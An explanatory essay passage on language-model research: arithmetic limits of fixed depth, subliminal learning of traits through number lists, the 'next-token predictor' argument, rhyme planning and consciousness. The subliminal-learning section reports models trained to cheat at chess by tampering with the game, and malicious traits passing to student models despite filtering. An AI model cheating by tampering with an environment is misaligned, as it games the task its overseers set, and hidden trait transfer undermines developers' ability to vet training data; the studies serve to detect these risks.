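Qwen3.5-2B seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would make sense if the model represents numbers partly as positions on circles, since a circle with two positions separates odd from even, but Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals to check. In the highest columns of the longest products, most of its mistakes were instead off by one, which looks more like a carry error.

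All five models have a fixed number of layers, but not all of them showed this pattern, so nobody could have predicted it from fixed depth alone. The tokenizer doesn't predict it either. Gemma reads single digits, as Qwen does, but its wrong digits were no more likely than chance to match the correct digit in being odd or even. Llama didn't show the pattern even when spaces between the digits made it read them one at a time. Llama and Gemma got far fewer products right, which may hide a similar pattern, although Qwen3.5-2B still showed it on three-digit multiplications, where it was right only 26.5% of the time.

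### From one pass to the whole model

Fixed depth is a good reason to expect errors when a model has to answer immediately and the answer depends on many sequential steps. One example is software that prompts a model for a yes or no, or a score from 1 to 10, without room for reasoning. The theorems don't establish how many steps are too many, so developers have to measure that for their own model and task.

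The argument fails when it goes from what a single pass cannot do to what the model cannot do. GPT-5 went from failing most multiplications to getting nearly all of them right, with the same architecture, because it could write out intermediate steps. A model can also write and run a short program that repeats a step a million times without using another layer. Its limits then depend on whether it has learned a reliable procedure and how many tokens it can use.

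Some models don't have a fixed depth. A looped transformer runs the same block of middle layers several times before it produces a token, and it can use more repetitions for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that about log *n* repetitions are enough to check whether two nodes in a graph are connected, whereas a transformer that writes about log *n* steps remains within TC0. Repeating layers is therefore more efficient in theory than writing steps for this problem. Their experiments used ordinary transformers and didn't test this.

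A looped model that repeats its layers about log *n* times can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, unless another widely believed conjecture is false. A transformer that can write enough steps can solve these problems, so a looped model would still sometimes need to write out steps.

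## Traits passed on through number lists

A model trained on lists of numbers written by another model can take on that model's preferences. Whether the two models share the same starting weights helps predict when this happens, even though those weights are random.

### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, in a paper since published in *Nature*, and called it subliminal learning. As Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* explains, they gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it continue sequences of whole numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on the prompts and the teacher's numbers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl.

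Later studies mostly follow the same steps. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and asked it for numbers. They removed replies that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the rest. The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time when asked which animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model.

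Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that gave malicious answers. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering may have missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

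The controls with different base models are stronger evidence against the idea that the lists contain a hidden reference to owls that any model could understand. If they did, a student built on a different model should pick up the owl preference too, but it didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Cheating at chess

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether number lists can pass on a harmful habit. They made Qwen3.6-27B cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. This model then acted as a teacher and wrote 100,000 number lists. Three student models trained on the lists cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on lists from teachers without the habit did so in at most 7.3% of games, so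 training on number lists doesn't in itself cause cheating.

However, these students received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, as well as the numbers. These probabilities contain much more information than the one token the teacher wrote.

Another experiment shows that students can pick up a trait without the teacher's probabilities. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 lists with the teacher's probabilities did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. Students trained on the written numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists to reach 17.0%, and their rate had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

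Ordinary text can carry skills in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on 11,000 of these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. Nemotron, a model from another family, did not improve when trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, scoring 9.8% before and 9.5% after. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

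### Why the same start matters

A hypothetical network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. Its liking for owls is *a*, and its answer to a number prompt is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 3, so its answer to the number prompt rises from 2 to 4.

A student with the same starting weights answers 2 and is trained to answer 4. Both weights affect the answer equally, so each training step raises them by the same amount, until *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. The student now gives the teacher's answer, and its liking for owls has doubled, though its training data contained only numbers.

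Now suppose the student starts with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 2.5. Training on the same data lowers its answer from 6 to 4 by reducing *a* to 2.5 and *b* to 1.5, which weakens this student's preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights from the shared start, and Δ_S the student's first small step towards the teacher's outputs. If training minimises the squared gap *g* between their outputs, then for small changes

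Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ *η* *g*² ≥ 0

where *η* is the size of the step and the dot means multiplying the changes weight by weight and adding up the results. The gap exists only because of the teacher's change, so closing it partly repeats that change. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the teacher learned its trait in one small step, the student's step can't weaken the trait either, to the same approximation.

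The theorem doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will acquire, and the amount can be zero. It also covers only a single small training step, while real training takes thousands. It concerns teachers whose weights have changed, so it doesn't directly apply to a teacher whose preference for cats comes only from an instruction in its prompt.

### Learning digits from noise

Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the theorem on small networks that recognise handwritten digits in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The teacher and student started with the same weights, and each had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, but trained the student only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55.3% of real digits on average,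 compared with 10% for guessing.

The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the steps and the direction that improves digit recognition was only 0.0075, but this overlap was enough for the student to learn to recognise digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from every step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10.1% of digits.

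The direction of the first step can predict how much a student will learn. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares this direction, measured before the student is trained, with the teacher's total change in weights. Across 54 kinds of noise, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's later accuracy. Madl had expected little transfer from one further kind, but the measure predicted 81.5% accuracy, and the student reached 82.5%.

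Starting weights therefore predict behaviour very well in these networks, but the two networks don't need to share all of them. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student new random weights in both hidden layers, and it still learned to recognise digits if there were enough extra outputs. When they replaced the weights that produce the ten digit outputs, accuracy fell to chance. Training never changes those weights in the student, so they work only if they already fit the teacher's.

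*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls a shared start a strict prerequisite in this kind of experiment. That seems too strong, given these results. The paper's formula explains why a shared start is enough for transfer, but not why transfer would require one.

### Do owls and numbers share a direction?

The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers written by a language model can carry the model's preference for owls. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that the link between owls and particular numbers arises in the model's output layer, through what they called token entanglement.

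A model scores each token by comparing its final vector with the token's row in the output table. The rows can all be at right angles to one another only if there are no more rows than entries in each row. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 40 times as many rows as entries per row, which means that many rows must overlap. Suppose all rows have length 1, and the row for a certain number has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the row for "owl". Moving the final vector 5 units towards "owl" then raises that number's score by 0.5, which makes it about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose row doesn't overlap with "owl". A teacher model that favours owls would therefore write this number slightly too often, and a student model that learns to write it would also move slightly towards "owl".

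Amjith and colleagues report that Zur and colleagues linked "owl" to "087" and found that putting "087" in a model's prompt can make the model favour owls.

Madl's experiments give the best evidence that such a channel exists. A teacher learned to prefer a single token, such as "seven", and a student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token. The student's probability for "seven" still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M. The words whose scores rose most were its neighbours in the output table, such as "eight" and "nine". When Madl edited the row for "seven" to remove its overlap with these neighbours, the probability fell below 0.001. A random edit of the same size had no effect. Removing the overlap also worked in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

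But "eight" and "seven" are much more closely related than owls and numbers. Madl also tried number lists, using a favourite digit as the trait. The digit's probability rose to only 0.017 and, as before, removing the overlap reduced it to zero. Even here the trait was closely related to the data, because most of the digit's neighbours were other numbers. Madl doesn't claim that overlap is the main channel for preferences passed on through number lists.

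The geometric link may also be weaker in larger models. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told two Llama models that they loved a certain number, then measured how likely they were to name each of 18 animals as their favourite. The average correlation between this likelihood and the overlap of the number's and animal's rows was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation. The tests used only prompts and trained no student models, so they can't show whether subliminal learning itself gets weaker with size.

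Tokenization is another difficulty for this explanation. Qwen tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so 087 isn't a single token that could overlap with "owl". Velmurugan found no positive link between whole numbers and animals in two small Qwen models, yet Qwen is one of the families where subliminal learning occurs most often. Single digits could still overlap with animals, but ten digits would have to distinguish a great many traits.

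### Rare tokens and the order of numbers

Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning still happens when training leaves out the entangled tokens. They traced most of the effect to divergence tokens, the places in a list where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. At most positions, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same digit, so the student can't learn from those positions which one it is copying. Brockers and colleagues put the share of divergence tokens at around 5%. Leaving these tokens out of training removes most of the effect, which is good evidence that they carry the signal, but it doesn't explain how learning to write an unusual digit leads the student to prefer owls.

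Shuffling numbers across all of a teacher's lists sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, which shouldn't happen if certain numbers carried the preference by themselves. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested older and smaller models with artificial lists. They drew each number at random, according to how often the teacher began a list with it. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So the frequency of certain numbers may explain much of the effect in some models and little in others.

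Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on particular tokens. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The vector changes what the model says about animals and, in ways specific to that model, which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which then affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector while the teacher wrote its number lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

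This account also explains why a model learns little from a different model's numbers. OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training OLMo to imitate those numbers does not push it towards the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, those whose vector could change the original model's favourite were mostly the ones that students came to prefer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not change the favourite, and students did not pick up those preferences.

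A single vector probably explains only part of the student's improvement, because the best one Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, while the student reached 59.8%.

### A fragile effect

Small changes to the set-up can make subliminal learning disappear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen2.5-7B students with different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One introduced the model as Qwen, one as ChatGPT, and one was empty. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves.

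| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves very often when tested with that prompt and almost never when tested with the Qwen prompt. When the training and test prompts differ, the figures in each column are nearly the same whatever the training prompt was, so they probably just reflect how each test prompt affects the model's answers. A developer who tested this student only with a different prompt would find no sign of the trait.

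The students above trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The add-on's size, called its rank, also affected how well traits passed on. The cat trait passed on best at rank 8 and the eagle trait at rank 64, while the dolphin trait didn't pass on at any rank. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, and they conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, even with the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't work. So LoRA isn't necessary, though it may make the effect easier to produce.

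### Green instead of emerald

Students often acquire something close to the teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared 30 possible answers at a time, such as 30 colours. When a teacher liked emerald, for example, training on its data could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than the student's probability of answering "emerald".

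In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's answer gained the most in the remaining 25%, compared with about 3% if all 30 answers had the same chance, which suggests that transfer isn't random. The answers that gained also tended to be related, such as colours of similar hue or animals of the same group. A test that measures only the teacher's answer, such as emerald, could therefore miss most of the change.

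It's also unclear whether students learn a preference or just a topic. Amjith and colleagues made some teachers love cats and others hate them. Students of the cat-hating teachers said they loved cats in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving ones. Results differed for other traits. For example, students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when their teacher loved crimson, but only 3% when their teacher hated it. So it would be a mistake to call the cat result a transfer of values, although the chess students clearly did change their behaviour.

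### From numbers to pictures

The same students also processed images differently after training, though they had trained only on numbers. Their base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accepts both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images, such as clouds, moved towards those of images showing the teacher's trait. For animal and colour traits, the average shift was about 5% of the way.

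Amjith and colleagues then used the students to interpret prompts for an unchanged image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. Colours and art styles hardly changed. The generator seems to take a colour from a single word in the prompt but to choose an unnamed animal from the whole prompt, so a small shift in every word can influence which animal appears.

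### Transfer without a shared start

Two copies of a finished model share both their random starting weights and everything they have learned since. Tang and colleagues separated these factors by using models that share only some of them. They had to train new models for this, because several published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out to have the same ones.

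They trained many students on number lists and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the whole model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
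| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the whole model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, far more often than chance would explain, and also between Pythia and OLMo. Sharing starting weights clearly helped in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no apparent difference unless the training text was also the same. The best predictor in both families is whether teacher and student are the same finished model, so starting weights are only part of what matters. The gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text, so these gains may be smaller in practice.

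Other ways of training depend even less on a shared start. In one common method, the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This method passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This transfer is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear", even if the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from training, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

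*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary writing can also carry traits between different models if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. A teacher model can express a preference in many more ways in ordinary writing than in numbers. A developer who trains a model on text from an unrelated one therefore can't assume that filtering out every mention of a trait will keep the new model from picking it up.

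## Arguments from "it only predicts the next word"

The students that cheated at chess in the previous section had learned only to predict lists of numbers. The task that developers train a model on can therefore be a poor description of what it learns. A popular argument about language models overlooks this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. When it runs, the model only multiplies tables of numbers and does a few other simple calculations.
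3. Therefore, it can't plan, understand what it writes or hold values.

The first two statements are roughly true, but the third doesn't follow from them without the further premise that no system with this training and these calculations could plan, understand or hold values. People who make the argument rarely state this premise, though it is the part that needs defending.

### The redescription fallacy

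Millière and Buckner (2024), in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to deny that a system has a mental capacity just because someone can describe its workings in simpler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. To rule out a capacity, a critic needs evidence that such parts can't produce it however they are organised.

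One standard reply is that the argument would also rule out human thought, because a brain is a collection of cells that exchange chemicals. The reply doesn't show that language models think. A critic can answer that brains and models differ in some important way, but the argument then depends on that difference, which the critic has to identify.

The other standard reply is that "next-token predictor" is only one of several true descriptions of a language model. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, points out that computers don't really do linear algebra either, since at a lower level there are only logic gates. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why anyone who wants the most basic description would stop at tokens instead of calling the model a number cruncher. We call the model a next-token predictor because its developers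 trained it to predict tokens. They then trained it further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it is more than a next-token predictor.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model's later training to the change in Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds. By contrast, many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and apparently never changed it for the new use. The argument is about what a product is for, so it can't establish that a chatbot understands its own advice. It does show that "only" is wrong for a model with later training.

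The low-level description also explains little. If one model can answer questions about baseball and another can explain how to whisk an egg, the fact that both predict tokens can't explain the difference. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that a token can be part of an action. If software carries out the commands a model writes and returns the results, the model chooses what to do by predicting tokens. GeneGPT, a system that can query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44.

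Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. The essay also draws on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will register next. If that theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models, though the comparison with evolution doesn't depend on it.

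### Why predicting one word can involve the next

Unlike claims about understanding, the claim that a next-token predictor can't plan ahead is easy to test. There is also reason to doubt it before testing any model, because predicting the next word can depend on anticipating later ones. Suppose a text begins "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is probably "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. If that noun has an 80% chance of being "accountant" and a 20% chance of being "bookkeeper", the best prediction gives "an" a probability of 80%. A model that can't anticipate the noun will predict the article less well.

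The same is true over longer stretches, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

P(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*xₙ* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁)

A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore write whole documents with the same statistics as real ones, including poems that rhyme. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this idea to imperfect models. It shows that if a test can tell a model's next *k* tokens from real text, the model's next-token predictions can be improved. So training to predict one token also favours models that get longer passages right. Like the theorems about depth, this result doesn't establish which model training will produce.

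Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning inside Qwen-3 models. Under their strict definition, a model plans only if (1) it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and (2) that representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning).

On sentences like the one about financial records, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the large model, features for words such as "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong often corrected the error. The smaller models sometimes made mistakes even when they had worked out what came next. On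 a related task, some worked out the right number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

### A rhyme in Claude

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku that involved looking further ahead. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that improvised would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

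When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at different positions in the prompt, but this affected the last word only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

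One clear case is enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor can't plan ahead, but it doesn't show how often Claude plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the rest, or Claude doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a small number of examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. The plan also covers only one line of verse, and it isn't evidence that Claude pursues goals over days or deliberates consciously about its rhymes.

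### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers have since tried similar experiments on open models, with mixed results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the next position, so information about the rhyme was available before the line began.

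They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Although the rhyme was readable at the line break in those two models, they kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote the second.

The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

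Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four small models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, a word added at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but had no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin selected features that make a model write a particular word, which could miss a plan in another form. A further test avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin sees this as a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, not a refutation.

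Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report planning in all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed a model's activations at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet and looked at how the second line changed. Gemma2-9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines written without steering, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish them. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

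Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker result with couplets. Changing the rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the new lines didn't lead up to that rhyme any better than the original lines had. They concluded that the models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning.

These studies don't necessarily conflict. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is a bit like giving the model a different first line, so it can alter the whole second line even if the model hasn't chosen a particular rhyming word. A line's wording can also slightly favour a sound even if the model didn't build the line around one word.

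Planning a sentence may be easier when the user supplies the ending. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model asked to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. When the requested length was below 11 words, nearly all its sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

All the models in these experiments are transformers that learned to predict the next token, yet they differ in whether and how they plan. We therefore can't predict from the training objective which of them will plan. Size isn't enough to predict this either, since Gemma-3-27B used the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't.

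### What next-word prediction does predict

The training objective can still be a good guide to a model's mistakes. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They start from Bayes' rule, which implies that

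P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how likely the answer is as ordinary text. It matters when the model is uncertain, but makes no difference when the question allows only one answer and the model assigns no probability to any other.

One of their tasks was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. Their test sentences included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and an altered version that begins "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle". Suppose a model estimates from the coded letters alone that "dogs" is three times as likely as "they", but "they" is 100 times as common in that position. Considering just these two words, the model gives "dogs" about a 3% chance. If it decoded better and put "dogs" at 1,000 times as likely from the letters, the chance would be 91%. So the bias toward common words should shrink as a model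 gets better at the task, but persist as long as its decoding is uncertain.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Likely text or common task | Unlikely text or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher, by likelihood of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, by likelihood of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
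| Encode a sentence in the cipher, by likelihood of the sentence | 21% | 11% |

Some of the errors look very much like the result of a preference for plausible text. GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The cipher shifted letters by 12 places, which is much rarer online than a shift of 13.

Tokenization hides the individual letters of words from the model, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, and McCoy and colleagues chose replacement words with the same number of letters and tokens as the originals.

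This is good evidence because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. A comparison between two models that differ only in their training objective would make it stronger. McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely answers are harder for a model, not that it can't produce them. Their prediction comes from the model's training objective and training text, so it doesn't support arguments based on matrix multiplication.

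Training a model to reason reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On most tasks, it did almost equally well on common and rare versions. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters, though the second version took far more reasoning tokens. On a sorting task made harder by using only words that begin with "i", it again did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at ordinary alphabetical order. The model dates from 2024, so the gaps may well be smaller in current models.

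### Understanding, values and the format of language

The disagreement over whether models understand is partly about what understanding is and partly about facts. Many sceptics think a model only matches patterns of words and has no internal states that represent the things those words describe. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it makes reliable behaviour possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone navigates with it, but not when they use it to soak up spilled milk.

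*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and on pictures of it. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This is strong evidence against the view that the model only matches strings of words, because the same feature responds to both text and images and affects what the model writes. But the model can also rely on memorised phrases and shallow shortcuts, so whether it does more than match strings may differ from task to task. Yetman argues that language models have representations in this sense, but leaves open whether these amount to understanding.

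Klein argues for a more sceptical view and avoids the redescription fallacy by supplying the missing premise. The argument concerns the format in which a system stores information. A list puts its items in a single order, while a family tree or a network of links has more structure. According to Klein, human language requires more structure than a list. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, "are" agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Klein then argues, from properties of the transformer that don't depend on its weights, that its working memory supports at most a list-like format. On this view, language models are models of the text people have written, not of the abilities people used to write it.

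This argument could be wrong, but it is specific enough to examine. A likely weak point is that programmers often build complicated formats out of simple ones, such as a network of links out of plain tables. Klein accepts this, and so has to rule out that a trained transformer does something similar. The examples also come from OpenAI's first GPT model. Even if Klein is right, it would follow only that language models use language differently from people. They could still use it well or plan a line of verse.

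Whether a model has values also depends on what "value" means. If a value is a stable tendency that guides choices in many situations, researchers can test for it by observing the model's behaviour and changing its internals. If holding a value requires consciously caring about something, the question is whether the model is conscious.

### When the material might matter

Some theories of consciousness do include a premise about what a system is made of. The philosopher John Searle's biological naturalism holds that particular biological processes in the brain cause consciousness, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion. A computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything, and in Searle's view, simulating a mind doesn't give a program a mind.

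Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of physical cause and effect, in which the parts of a system affect one another so that the whole does more than its parts would separately. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the hardware is wired, not on which program it runs. Proponents argue that ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness even if they ran a perfect simulation of a brain. But the theory doesn't require living cells, so a machine with suitable wiring could be conscious.

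The reply that brains are only chemistry doesn't work against either theory. A biological naturalist agrees that brains are made of chemicals and thinks that this chemistry matters. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a well-known reason to doubt that it does. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving normally and saying that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could fade while they sincerely reported no difference. Someone who thinks biology is essential has to accept that this could happen.

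A conversation with a chatbot can't tell us whether integrated information theory is right. Suppose engineers ran the same language model on an ordinary chip and on a machine with the kind of wiring that the theory requires for consciousness. If both did the same arithmetic, they would write the same text, but the theory could still imply that only one was conscious. By Bayes' rule, text that is equally likely whether or not the theory is right doesn't change the odds that it is.

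A model's statements about its feelings may also just follow what people have written, as Claude's explanation of how it adds did. Developers can train a model to affirm or deny that it is conscious, and researchers made Claude claim to be a bridge by turning up a single feature. Researchers therefore test theories of consciousness mainly on people, for example by comparing brain activity during wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia. These tests still rely on what people report, and to apply the results to a computer, researchers must assume which differences between brains and computers matter.
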